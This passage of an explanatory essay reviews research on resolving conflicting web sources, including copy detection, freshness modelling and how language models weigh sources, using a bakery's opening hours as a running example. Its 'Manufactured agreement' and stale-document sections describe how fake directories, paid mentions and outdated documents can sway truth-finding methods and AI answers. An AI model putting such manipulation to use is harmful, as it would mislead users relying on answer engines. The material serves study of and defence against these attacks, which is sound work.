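### Shared errors as a sign of copying

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) proposed a way to detect copying using only the values that sources give. Accurate sources often agree because there is usually only one correct value. But there are many possible wrong values, so independent sources seldom make the same mistake. A shared error is therefore much better evidence of copying than a shared correct value.

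Their introductory example has five sources that state where five computer scientists work.

| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
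| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

Source 1 is right about all five people. Sources 4 and 5 copied Source 3, and Source 5 added a mistake of its own. A majority vote gets DeWitt, Carey and Halevy wrong because Sources 3, 4 and 5 give the same false value for each. Those shared errors are evidence of copying, whereas Sources 1 and 2 share only true values. Without Sources 4 and 5, the vote gets DeWitt and Halevy right by two to one and ties three ways on Carey. Source 1's better record on the other researchers breaks the tie in its favour.

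The method detects copying using its estimate of which values are false, but that estimate depends on which sources copied. It therefore uses another loop, alternating between estimating the false values and estimating the copying.

In the paper's formula, with the settings the researchers used for a test on bookshops, the odds of copying start at 1 to 4. Each shared true value multiplies the odds by 1.2, each shared false value multiplies them by about 400, and each difference divides them by five. If two directories agree on ten correct entries and differ on three, the odds of copying are about 1 to 80. If they also share one mistake, the odds rise to about 5 to 1.

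The factor of 400 assumes that a fact has 100 equally common wrong values. With ten, the factor would be about 40, and it would be lower still for a wrong value that many people arrive at independently. For example, many shops close at 5 p.m., so two directories might each have guessed that time. If the same five directories also gave Alder Lane's phone number with the same wrong digit, an engine could be far more confident that they shared a source.

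The method reduces a probable copier's vote instead of ignoring it, because the copier may have found some values independently. Suppose four of the five directories each copy 80% of their entries from the fifth. Each of those four then counts as 0.2 of a vote, and all five together count as 1.8 votes. With the earlier accuracy figures, the probability that the bakery's page is right and the directories are wrong is about 0.81.

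Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava used 24,364 listings from 877 sellers on AbeBooks to try to work out who wrote each book. They checked the results for 100 books against the covers. Majority vote was right for 71% of them, and its most common mistake was to leave out an author. Allowing for sellers' accuracy raised the figure to 79%, allowing for copying between sellers raised it to 83%, and allowing for both raised it to 87%.

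The test also showed that a source can be widely copied without being accurate. The method estimated that about 17 other sellers had copied from a seller called Caiman, which was right only 55% of the time. A vote among the ten most copied sellers gave the correct authors for 58% of the books.

### Stock prices and flight times

Li, Dong and colleagues (2012), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, tested these methods on data that people depend on. They collected stock data from 55 websites in July 2011 and flight times and gates from 38 websites in December 2011. The sites disagreed about 83% of the stock items and 39% of the flight items, even after the researchers treated nearly identical values as the same. They had expected both datasets to be fairly clean.

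Some of these disagreements arose because sites used the same term for different things. One site might list a flight's departure time as when the plane left the gate, and another as when it took off. A bakery's closing time can be similarly ambiguous, since it may mean when the kitchen stops or when the door is locked. For flights, however, plain errors caused more than half of the conflicts the researchers examined.

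On one day's data, the most common value was correct for 90.8% of stock items and 86.4% of flight items. But when only 50% to 60% of the sites agreed on the most common value for a flight item, it was correct just half the time.

Copying was a large part of the problem for flights. The researchers found five groups, totalling 16 sites, whose members gave the same values for every item they had in common. Some sites displayed a partner's logo, some passed users' queries to another site, and some embedded another site's search form. The two largest groups were right only 71% and 53% of the time. For stocks, 11 sites took their data from one supplier, Financial Content, but the copying did less damage because that data was 92% accurate.

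| Method | Correct on flights | Correct on stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 86.4% | 90.8% |
| Majority vote with one site from each copying group | 92.7% | 92.3% |
| TruthFinder | 79.3% | 91.1% |
| AccuCopy, which estimates accuracy and copying | 94.3% | 89.2% |
| AccuCopy, given the measured accuracy and known copying | 96.0% | 95.8% |

On flights, TruthFinder did worse than a simple vote because the copying groups agreed with each other and so appeared accurate. AccuCopy, a later version of the 2009 method, corrected for this. On stocks, though, it treated figures that were very close to the truth as errors. When two sites shared such a figure, it counted this as evidence of copying and gave less weight to sites that were in fact independent. When Li and colleagues gave it information on which sites copied and how accurate each one was, it did best on both sets of data.

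More sources didn't always help either. The researchers added sites one at a time, starting with the best. For most methods, the results peaked at five sites for stocks and nine for flights, then got worse.

The study also contains cases like Alder Lane's. In seven of 20 flight errors that AccuCopy made, more than half of the sites gave the wrong value, and at most three other sites agreed with the airline. But the researchers treated the airlines' own websites as correct, so the study can't show how often an official source is right. For stocks, they took the correct answers from a vote among five well-known financial sites, which could also share a mistake.

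### Google's Knowledge-Based Trust

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google applied a similar loop to much of the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015). They estimated how trustworthy a website was from the share of its facts that were correct, instead of from how many other sites linked to it. They used 2.8 billion statements, such as "Barack Obama's nationality is American", that 16 programs had extracted from more than two billion pages.

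The main addition in "Knowledge-Based Trust" was to separate a website's mistakes from those of the programs that read it. In an example with eight pages and five programs, four pages give Obama's nationality as American and two give it as Kenyan. The programs misread several pages, so each nationality is extracted 12 times and a simple count produces a tie. The method estimates that some programs are unreliable and attributes much of the support for "Kenyan" to their errors rather than to the pages. An answer engine needs the same distinction so that, if it misreads a bakery's opening hours, it doesn't treat the error as the bakery's.

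The researchers scored 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites for trustworthiness, and the scores had almost no relation to PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on links. They examined 100 websites with high trust scores and judged 85 to be trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. Many links to a page therefore show that people find it interesting, not that many sources confirm what it says.

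The method would be of limited use for Alder Lane. It produced scores only where it had correctly extracted at least five statements, and 74% of the pages in the data yielded fewer than that. It also didn't solve the problem of copying. A website that scraped an accurate one would look accurate too, and a false value copied to many pages would look well supported. The Google researchers wrote that detecting copying across billions of sources needed more work.

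### Truth discovery with language models

The newer methods use language models in two ways. In one, the model replaces the voting formula. Kucuk, Paton and colleagues (2026), in *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models*, gave a model the conflicting values with the names of their sources and asked it for the correct ones. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, beat four older methods on all three of their datasets, which covered books, films and flights and included the flight data from 2011. On flights it scored 0.91, compared with 0.82 for the best older method. The score combines the share of correct values a method finds with the share of its answers that are correct.

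This is a smaller advance in handling copying than it appears. None of the four older methods was designed to detect copying, and the researchers didn't include AccuCopy. The model also saw source names such as "aa", for American Airlines, and the correct answers came from the airlines' websites, so a model that simply trusted the airline would have done well. Hiding the flight numbers barely changed the results, but that test was meant to stop the model from using remembered timetables, not source names.

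A larger model wasn't always better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on books but scored only 0.34 on flights, because it returned few of the correct values. The researchers had picked the prompt that worked best for GPT-4o mini, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the larger model could do with a prompt chosen for it.

The other approach treats the AI models as the sources that disagree. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) tested 13 systems built on five underlying models with multiple-choice questions. Six of the 13 used the same weak model, Llama 3.2, and tended to make the same mistakes. On 160 general-knowledge questions, a majority vote was right 62.4% of the time. Dawid–Skene, an older method that estimates each source's accuracy from agreement between sources, scored 50.0% because it ranked the six weak systems as the most reliable. Reducing the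 weight of systems that shared a model, so that each group counted as about one vote, raised the score to 71.6%.

The experiments showed that looking for shared errors can fail when the copiers are in the majority. A method that estimates the truth from the votes then treats the copiers' answers as correct, so it finds no shared errors and doesn't discount them. In a test with an artificial group whose members all gave the same wrong answers, this kind of detection was right about 46% of the time. Counting how often systems agreed, whether or not they seemed to be right, raised that to about 72%, and knowing which systems shared a model raised it to about 86%.

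For Alder Lane, this means an engine shouldn't rely on shared mistakes to detect copying among the directories if those directories are also its main evidence of what is true. It would do better to find out who supplies their data. Some directories name their supplier at the foot of the page or in their terms.

Other recent work hardly deals with sources. *ConflictScore* (2026), a measure of how models handle conflicting evidence, gives every document the same weight. In a first attempt to change this, a model rated the documents' trustworthiness before revising its answers, but its score rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

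### Manufactured agreement

Some copying is a by-product of cheap data collection, but people also create agreement on purpose, because models tend to favour repeated claims. A company can make itself look like several sources by paying bloggers to mention it, setting up a network of websites that recommend it, or publishing a list of the best products in its field with its own at the top.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava simulated an attack by fake sources on their method, using 25 ordinary sources of which only five were independent. A thousand fake sources that only copied each other couldn't make the method accept one false value. But six were enough when they copied only half of their values and filled in the rest at random. Four were enough when they took most of their values from one fake source that was accurate about everything except the targeted fact. Falsifying five facts at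 once this way took more than 700 fake sources.

A fraudster could therefore build a few directories with correct hours for every bakery in the county and one false entry. An engine that rated them by general accuracy would trust them. The simulation is small, and its exact numbers would differ on the real web, but it shows why an engine needs evidence about who runs a site as well as how often the site is right.

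*Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, May 2026) reported on a BBC investigation which found that misleading pages could influence Google's AI Overviews and other chatbots. Google had changed its spam policies to cover such attempts. The new wording, which Search Engine Roundtable compared with an archived copy, adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to the definition of spam. Sites that break the policies may rank lower or disappear from the results.

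Google forbids several practices that create artificial agreement between websites. Website owners may not republish or combine content from other sites without adding value, or create multiple sites to hide how much content they are mass-producing. A directory that scrapes its entries could break these rules even if nobody meant to deceive anyone about Alder Lane.

Google also warned, in its May 15 guide for website owners, that seeking inauthentic mentions "isn't as helpful as it might seem", because its systems favour good content and block spam. According to Search Engine Roundtable, Google's Gary Illyes gave a similar warning at an event in Sydney the same day, comparing bought mentions to paid links, which Google says it detects and ignores. This account comes from a LinkedIn post by Kenichi Suzuki, written after a software company began promoting automated buying of mentions.

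Google has a reason to say that manipulation doesn't work, since fewer people will try it if they believe this. Its statements are therefore better evidence of what it forbids than of what it can detect. In October, *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that Google's John Mueller had advised against tactics such as list articles because the company's systems would eventually catch up, which suggests that some of these tactics still work. The same month, Google extended its spam guidelines to another kind of spam in user-generated content (Montti, 2026, *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam*).

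Lists in which companies rank themselves first seem to have lost some of their effect. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports that AI Overviews now cite such lists 38% less. Of the AI answers that did use one, 83% left out the company that had published it, so the company gained little from ranking itself first. But those answers could still have named competitors from the list, which the company had chosen.

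Enforcement on the sites is difficult, as Southern (2026) notes in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, citing a paper from Cornell Tech. One obstacle is that a paid mention can appear on a genuine blog or forum that also has honest posts, so removing the whole site would lose good evidence. An engine can instead check each claim. If ten blogs call Alder Lane the best bakery in the county, in similar words and within the same week, the engine should count them as one recommendation until it finds a reason to think the bloggers visited the shop separately.

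### When copying does no harm

Copying a claim doesn't make it false. If the five directories share a feed that is right 70% of the time, and no other source is available, the probability that 5 p.m. is correct is still 70%. Discovering the shared feed reduces five pieces of evidence for 5 p.m. to one, but it isn't evidence against 5 p.m.

The copies can be more credible if the feed originated with the business itself. Suppose the baker had entered her hours with a data supplier, which passed them on to all five directories. An engine should then treat the listed hours as her own statement, and check whether she made it before or after she last changed her website.

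Discounting a group of related sources can also lower accuracy when the group is right. When Berti-Equille added ten slightly altered copies of the most accurate system to the original 13 systems, the accuracy of majority vote rose from 61.2% to 80.8%, because the copies were mostly correct. The method that counted them as one family stayed at 71% to 72%. Neither of the two ways she tested to predict whether discounting would help, without known answers, worked reliably. But using 20 questions with known answers to pick the single best system beat every method of combining them. An engine could do something similar by checking a directory against a few shops whose hours it has confirmed.

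Aggregators also sometimes correct what they copy. A directory may phone a business, compare two suppliers, or act on a customer's report, and Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava count any value a copier has revised as the copier's own contribution. Such a change is visible when a site that normally matches the feed differs from it. If a sixth directory agreed with the other five about every shop on the street but gave 4 p.m. for Alder Lane, its entry would be more informative than theirs, because somebody had probably changed it for a reason.

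## Freshness and how fast a fact changes

The sources on Alder Lane may disagree because each was right at a different time. Perhaps the bakery closed at 6 p.m. on Saturdays seven years ago, when somebody wrote the forum post, and the baker has shortened her hours three times since. If so, nobody lied or confused two shops, and the engine only has to find the most recent closing time, which is difficult because the website and the directories are undated. Even a dated page may not help, since a date can mark several different events.

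### Four dates

| Date | What it marks | How an engine can estimate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | When the page first appeared | A date on the page or in its code, or the earliest archived copy | An old article can reappear under a new date |
| Last edit | When somebody last changed the page | A "last updated" label, the web server's date, or a comparison of saved copies | The edit may have left the claim alone |
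| Last check | When somebody last compared the claim with reality | A note such as "hours confirmed in May", or a dated visit | Few pages record it |
| Validity period | When the fact held | A stated start or end date, or a later notice that replaces the claim | Most pages give neither |

Suppose the baker posted her hours in March 2022, checked them a year later, began closing earlier in 2024 and replaced a photograph on the page in June 2026. Nobody has checked the closing time for more than three years, and it has been wrong for two, but the page's edit date makes it look only a few months old.

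Some website owners change date stamps on purpose, because search engines often rank pages that look new higher. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) notes that most updates to web pages are minor, and that fixing a typo can reset the date. A search engine can reduce this problem by comparing saved copies of a page and dating the sentence about opening hours instead of the whole page. This gives only a range of dates, because a crawler doesn't know when, or how many times, a page changed between two visits (*Change Rate Estimation and Optimal Freshness in Web Page Crawling*, 2020).

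The date of a crawler's visit shows only that the page carried the claim that day, not that anyone had checked it. An engine may also use an old copy of a page that the owner has since corrected. This is one possible reason for the outdated hours in AI Overviews that Map Observer's *Fixing Google AI Overviews Business Hours Errors* (2026) describes.

### A simple model of ageing

Search engines have long had to estimate whether their saved copies of web pages are out of date. Cho and Garcia-Molina (1999), in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, assumed that each page changes at random, at its own steady average rate, and calculated how likely a copy is to still match the original. The same calculation works for a bakery's website, which is a kind of copy of the facts about the bakery. The site matched those facts when the baker wrote it, but they may have changed since.

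If a fact changes r times a year on average, the chance that it has stayed the same since a statement was made t years ago is exp(−rt). If we divide those t years into n short intervals, the chance of a change in any one interval is about rt/n, so the chance of no change in any of them is about (1 − rt/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−rt). The rates below are illustrative.

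| Fact about a bakery | Changes per year (r) | Still holds after a week | After a year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding date | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Street address | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Opening hours | 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Price of a loaf | 1 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.05 |

The probability that a statement is right today is this figure multiplied by the probability that the statement was right when somebody made it. Suppose an official page has not been updated for three years, and such pages are accurate 97% of the time when posted. The probability that its opening hours are still right is 0.97 × exp(−0.9), or about 0.39. Suppose also that a customer read the hours on the shop door a week ago, and customers report such things correctly 80% of the time. The probability that the customer's report is right is still about 0.80, because hours rarely change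 within a week. The two probabilities add up to more than 1 because each is calculated from one source alone.

The customer is therefore the better source here, although the owner was more accurate when writing. The official page would have been the better source until it was about eight months old. A founding date doesn't change, so r is zero and age alone is no reason for doubt. A newspaper report of the shop's opening in 1998 may be better than last week's directory entry, since the reporter was there.

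At Alder Lane, the owner edited her map listing five months ago. If she set the hours then, and listings are as accurate as official pages when posted, the listing's 3 p.m. has a 0.86 probability of being correct today. Her website has no date, but an engine can average over its possible ages. If the page is equally likely to be any age up to six years, its 4 p.m. has a 0.45 probability of being correct. Even if the forum post was right when it was written seven years ago, the chance that the hours have stayed the same since then is only 0.12.

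An engine could estimate r from the history of similar shops, but counting the changes it sees underestimates the rate. Suppose it checks a shop once a year and finds new hours on 30% of its visits. Some of those years contained two changes, so the true rate is higher than 0.3 a year. Solving 1 − exp(−r) = 0.3 gives about 0.36.

### What the model leaves out

The biggest omission from this estimate is that owners correct their pages. If the baker always updated her website when her hours changed, the hours on an old page would still be current. Suppose she would have corrected them in 80% of cases. The chance that three-year-old hours are still current is then 0.41 / (0.41 + 0.59 × 0.2), or about 0.78 instead of 0.41. The new photograph therefore does matter, because it shows that somebody still maintains the site and might have corrected the hours if they had changed, even though it doesn't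 show that the baker checked them.

Facts can also change back. A shop that alternates between summer and winter hours may have changed them six times in three years and now have the same hours it started with. If a fact switches at random between two values at a rate of 0.3 per year, the chance that it has its original value after three years is 0.58.

Another assumption is that the rate stays constant. A new owner may change the hours twice in a month, and a mayor's term ends on a known date, so a change of mayor is much more likely then than at other times. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) gives the example of the Olympic medal table, which changes within hours during the Games and not at all between them. Of the 4,031 questions in the paper's dataset, 1,121 had answers whose rate of change depended on circumstances like these.

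The model also needs a separate rule for facts that never change. *Change Detection and Notification of Webpages* (2019) criticises the usual version for assuming that every page changes, even one that will stay the same until it is removed. An engine that assigned a small positive rate of change to every fact would gradually lose confidence in a correct founding date.

### Closed shops and other hard cases

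A shop's website can stay online unchanged after the shop closes. The owner may have paid for the domain years ahead, and the person who updated the site may have left. Owners are therefore less likely to correct a page after closing than after changing their hours, so an unchanged website is weak evidence that a shop is open.

Recent activity is better evidence. Suppose that one in seven bakeries with websites this old shut more than six months ago. None of the closed ones has been reviewed in the past six months, and neither has one in five of the open ones. If a search finds no recent reviews, the odds of closure rise from 1:6 to 5:6, a probability of about 45%. That isn't enough to announce a closure, which would repeat the mistake that lost The Viridian Bookshop customers. The engine should give the listed hours, mention that it found no recent sign of activity and suggest phoning first.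 A single credible review from last week would make it nearly certain that the bakery is open, because shops that close for good rarely reopen.

The engine should link an old forum post about a since-fixed fault to the machines it concerns instead of discarding it for its age. Suppose owners of a coffee machine complained of leaks in 2023, and the maker changed the seal in 2024. Their reports are still true of the 2023 machines, and somebody buying one second-hand needs the warning, but they no longer describe a new machine. The maker has an interest in announcing that the fault is fixed, so reports from later owners are better evidence of whether the new seal worked.

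A new article can repeat an old error. If a magazine copies a business's hours from a directory this week, those hours are only as current as the directory's last check. When a report of a United Airlines bankruptcy spread in 2008, it was already six years old.

Yadav (2026), in *When Old Facts Return*, measured how much damage such repetition can do. He tested a memory system for AI that replaces an old value when a statement gives a new one. Its answers were 98.5% accurate on 130 facts drawn from software fixes, each with an old and a new value. He then fed it all the old statements again, as if an AI had reopened old files, and accuracy fell to 10.8%. Accuracy rose to 97.7% when he blocked the system from restoring any value it had already replaced.

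But that block would also reject a real return to an old value. Yadav proves that no fixed rule can tell the two cases apart if it sees only the values and the order in which they arrived. Suppose an engine reads 5 p.m., then 4 p.m., then 5 p.m. again. The baker may have gone back to her old hours, or somebody may have copied an old page. To decide, the engine needs evidence that the hours changed, such as a notice from the baker. The proof doesn't depend on the accuracy figures, which come from a single small study by a company author, who tested the block on the same cases that had revealed the problem.

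The newest statement isn't always the one to use, because it may announce a change that hasn't happened yet. Suppose the baker writes on February 10 that she will close at 3 p.m. from March 1. Until March, her older page is still right. *ConflictRAG* (2026) presents a system that resolves conflicts between time periods by ranking documents by recency, and a customer who used such a system on February 15 could easily get the wrong time. After March 1 the notice is probably right, but plans fall through, so a report from someone who has visited since then is useful. An expired holiday notice can also mislead, since "closed until January 2" may still be the newest text on the site in June.

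### What an outdated document does to an answer

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, built 96,124 questions from facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, and tested three models on 10,000 of them. They gave the models the current date, the date of each passage and an instruction to prioritise the most current information.

In one comparison, every prompt contained three passages. One had the current answer, and the other two were either both irrelevant, or one irrelevant and one outdated.

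| Model | Outdated passage present? | Fully correct answers | Wrong or misleading answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 93.0% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | 81.1% | 14.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 77.2% | 4.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 54.5% | 19.9% |

The order of the passages mattered too. Given only the current and the outdated passage, Llama answered correctly 90% of the time when the current one came first and 75% when it came last. Qwen did better when the current one came last, answering correctly 70% of the time, compared with 42% when it came first. A model that used the dates properly would have done equally well in either order.

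The researchers also tried to remove outdated pages during the search by lowering every page's score as it aged, at the same rate for every fact. This reduced the share of searches with an outdated page in the top five results from 88% to 50%, but it also reduced the share with a correct page from 87% to 70%.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested whether an outdated document can make a model abandon a correct answer. They collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, such as the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule a 40-year-old doctrine on federal agencies. They counted a failure only if the model answered correctly without the document and wrongly with it. A single line giving a year and the old recommendation made a Llama model abandon 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model 37%. When the prompt also told the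 models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers in a similar test.

The models could have been ignoring dates, or reading them without working out what they implied. Ahmed and colleagues tested this by giving four models the same old document for 50 of the reversals and changing only the date of the question, from before the reversal to after it. This had little effect on the answers. But when the prompt also stated when the old recommendation had stopped applying, Qwen 2.5 72B switched correctly in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B switched in 47 cases when the prompt gave the end date in prose and in all 50 when it gave the date in a table. Smaller models improved less.

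The larger models could therefore use a validity period but didn't infer one from a publication date, which doesn't by itself show when a recommendation ended. This suggests that a shop should write "these hours apply from March 1" instead of relying on the page's date stamp, and that an engine should pass such dates to the model with the claim.

### How dates affect ranking

Fang and colleagues tested whether models prefer passages that merely look new. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, to rank 100 passages for each of 129 search queries. They then added an invented publication date to each passage, from 1926 for the top one to 2025 for the last, and asked for a new ranking. The top ten became newer by 0.8 to 4.8 years on average, and one passage moved 95 places. In a second test, four models chose between two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. Giving the chosen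 passage an old date and the other a new one reversed up to 25% of choices on average.

The models' preference for newer dates is real but smaller than it may sound. Ranking by date alone would have made the top ten 90 years newer. The design may also overstate the effect, because the top ten started with the oldest dates and even a random reshuffle would have made it newer.

*FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite when it tested 19 re-rankers, programs that reorder search results before a model reads them. Each question asked for a current fact, such as a football club's present coach, and came with one correct passage and 50 wrong ones, all with dates. The re-rankers often put older, more detailed passages first. Of the wrong passages they ranked above the correct one, between 84% and 98% were outdated, although that share would be less striking if most of the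 50 were outdated.

The two results are compatible. In the first, dates affected choices when the texts were about equally good or the date was irrelevant. In the second, dates had too little effect when they should have determined the choice. The re-rankers gave more weight to how well a passage matched the question than to its date, and did not adjust those weights for the kind of fact.

An and colleagues also tested setting that balance in advance, by adding a constant preference for new documents. They scored results from 0 to 100, higher when the correct passage was nearer the top. The preference raised the score on changing facts from 62 to 78, but lowered it on general questions with random dates from 61 to 40. With a better-worded instruction to the re-ranker, the score was 78 on the first set and still 61 on the second. *Re3* (2025) describes a system that learns how much weight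 to give the date for each query.

Models can also respond to the wrong date. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models an older and a newer version of a Wikipedia page, each with its true revision date. In one pair, the versions gave different teams for the ice hockey player Jordan Harris, and the question asked about his team on July 16, 2025, when the newer version was correct. The researchers then added a supposed collection date to each version, July 16 for one and July 17 for the other, and swapped these dates between runs.

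The collection date doesn't affect where Harris played. Yet across 595 pages, five open models lost between 37.6 and 51.4 percentage points of accuracy when the older version was given the question's date. Qwen 2.5 72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. On a separate set of 128 pages, telling the models not to choose by collection date hardly helped. Apparently the models tended to choose the version whose collection date matched the question's. A preference for whichever version was collected first can't fully explain the losses, because they were also large when the other version was dated the day before the question.

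GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost at most 2.3 points on the same 128 pages, so newer models may mostly avoid this mistake. The experiment doesn't show whether they also avoid the others. Swapping dates that were months away from the question had much less effect on the open models too.

Answer engines cite newer pages than ordinary search returns. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) reports that the median age of the pages answer engines cited about cars was between 148 and 217 days, compared with 493 days for Google's results. The figures cover only pages with a detectable date, which may exclude many small businesses' websites. They also don't show whether the models selected newer pages or their search systems retrieved more of them.

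### Whether models track how fast a fact changes

When asked directly, models can roughly identify which facts change. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, asked 12 models whether the answers to real users' questions were stable. The best, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.875 out of 1, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.807, where random guessing would have scored 0.637. A small classifier that the researchers trained for the task scored higher, at 0.906. An earlier paper, *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023), describes training a small language model to predict how long a fact will last.

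Models do worse when they have to estimate the rate. Piryani and colleagues asked six models to do this by choosing from 12 classes, ranging from "within an hour" to "never". Gemma 3 27B did best, choosing the correct class 52% of the time and coming within one class 79% of the time. A near miss can still matter. If an engine assumes that a price changes 0.3 times a year when the true rate is once a year, it will give a year-old price a 74% chance of being current instead of 37%.

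Gemma also rarely adjusted its estimate to the circumstances. The researchers asked it the same question in two contexts where the answer changes at different rates, such as the medal table during and between Games. It got both rates right in only 14.8% of cases. The results are less certain than they look because another model supplied the correct labels, and human annotators agreed with those labels on 76% of a sample. All six models tested are also well behind current ones.

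Re-rankers often choose old passages, and the open models that Oh and colleagues tested often chose the older version when given a matching collection date, so the evidence so far doesn't show that models simply favour new text. It also doesn't show that they discount each claim according to how fast that kind of fact changes. Ahmed and colleagues found that models sometimes recognised a document as outdated and followed it anyway. An engine may therefore do better to classify the fact first, for example as a founding date or a closing time, and then calculate the discount for age outside the model.

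## How language models and answer engines choose between sources now

An engine that searches for Alder Lane Bakery's Saturday closing time may retrieve the bakery's website, which lists 4 p.m., and five directories that list 5 p.m. Researchers use experiments and audits to study how models choose between such pages. In an experiment, they give a model conflicting documents and change one feature, such as the name of the source. In an audit, they ask a working product questions and check its answers or citations.

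The early experiments changed the text of a page but not its source. In 2024, Wan and colleagues paired contentious questions with real web pages that supported opposite answers. According to Chen and Chen's summary in *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025), models relied heavily on how closely a page matched the question, for example by sharing its keywords. Scientific references and a neutral tone, which people often value, made little difference. Putting the question at the top of a page made models much more likely to give the answer that page supported.

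### The order of sources

Schuster and colleagues tested how the type of source affects which of two conflicting claims a language model chooses. They took 373 invented people, organisations, products and other entities, and changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or the location of a headquarters, to produce 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions. The two values in each pair were equally plausible, and the models couldn't rely on facts learned in training because none of the entities existed. The researchers attributed the descriptions to four types of made-up source: government agencies, newspapers, named people and social media users. Thirteen models with downloadable weights, from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, had to pick one of the two values.

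For each pair, the researchers measured how much the sources changed the probability that a model gave to an answer:

preference = P(answer A, sources shown) − P(answer A, no sources shown)

Suppose a model assigns 4 p.m. a probability of 0.50 when it sees no sources, and 0.62 when a government agency says 4 p.m. and a social media user says 5 p.m. The model's preference for the agency on this pair is 12 percentage points. The researchers averaged these preferences over all the pairs, and showed each pair in both orders because models often favour one position.

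All 13 models preferred a description with a source to one without. Overall, they preferred government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users, and 11 of the models ranked both government and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title had little effect.

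This order would often work for a company's legal name, which a government register determines, but it would work badly if the model also used it for a closing time. The experiment doesn't show what a model would do with Alder Lane's website. Some of the invented entities were organisations, but the sources never included an entity's own statement or a directory.

Without sources, there was also no good reason to prefer either value, so declining to choose was the best response. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models rarely chose it. The three OLMo models gave it an average probability of 1% or less, and only one model, Qwen2.5 32B, gave it more than 50%.

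Asking a model which source it finds more credible is not a reliable way to learn which one it will follow. Schuster and colleagues compared models' credibility ratings with their choices in 195 cases. In 38 of them, the model tended to follow the source it rated as less credible.

### Repetition against rank

The researchers then set one government agency against social media users, and presented the social media claim in three ways.

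| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference | What the models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate tables from two users | 33.90 points | The social media claim |
| The same table twice, from one user | 30.04 points | The social media claim |
| One table with two users named above it | 6.17 points | The government claim |

Repeating one user's table changed the models' preference by 30 points, although the repetition added no evidence. Attributing a single table to two users, which does add some evidence, changed it by only 6. The models seem to have responded to how often the text appeared rather than how many sources supported it. They even preferred a repeated claim with no source to a sourced claim that appeared once.

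A model would normally receive five directory entries for Alder Lane as five separate passages, the arrangement in which repetition had the most effect. But the entries may be copies of one feed, which would make them weak evidence. If the engine merged them into one passage listing all five directories, the effect would probably be smaller.

Schuster and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of repetition by instructing models to assess the credibility of the sources and ignore "simple repetition". This helped, but it usually didn't restore the original order of sources. Fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further) worked better. They trained Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as it had originally given when the table appeared once. The training examples used only newspapers and named people, and the tests used government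 agencies and social media users.

When a government claim competed with an unsourced one, the training and an instruction to consider credibility together reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government claim. When the rival claim came from social media, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%. However, because the training teaches a model to keep its original ranking of sources, it would also preserve any mistakes in that ranking.

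All 13 models date from 2024 or early 2025, and they had to answer without reasoning first, using tables instead of ordinary web pages. The results are good evidence that repetition can matter more to a model than the source, but a poor guide to how often this happens in a current answer engine.

### Familiar names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from six providers with real sources. Each model saw two versions of the same news story, research paper or product, attributed to different outlets, journals or shops, and had to choose the better one, for instance the story with higher journalistic standards. Since the content was equivalent, a steady preference had to come from the source's name. Several models had strong preferences, and those models mostly agreed with each other.

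The models' preferences depended on the subject. They chose a paper attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the paper was about health, but 19% of the time when it was about computer vision. They chose the electronics chain Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. An engine needs this flexibility to rank sources according to the fact in question. But subject knowledge isn't enough, because a food magazine's writers may know more about bread than Alder Lane's baker, but they don't decide when her shop closes.

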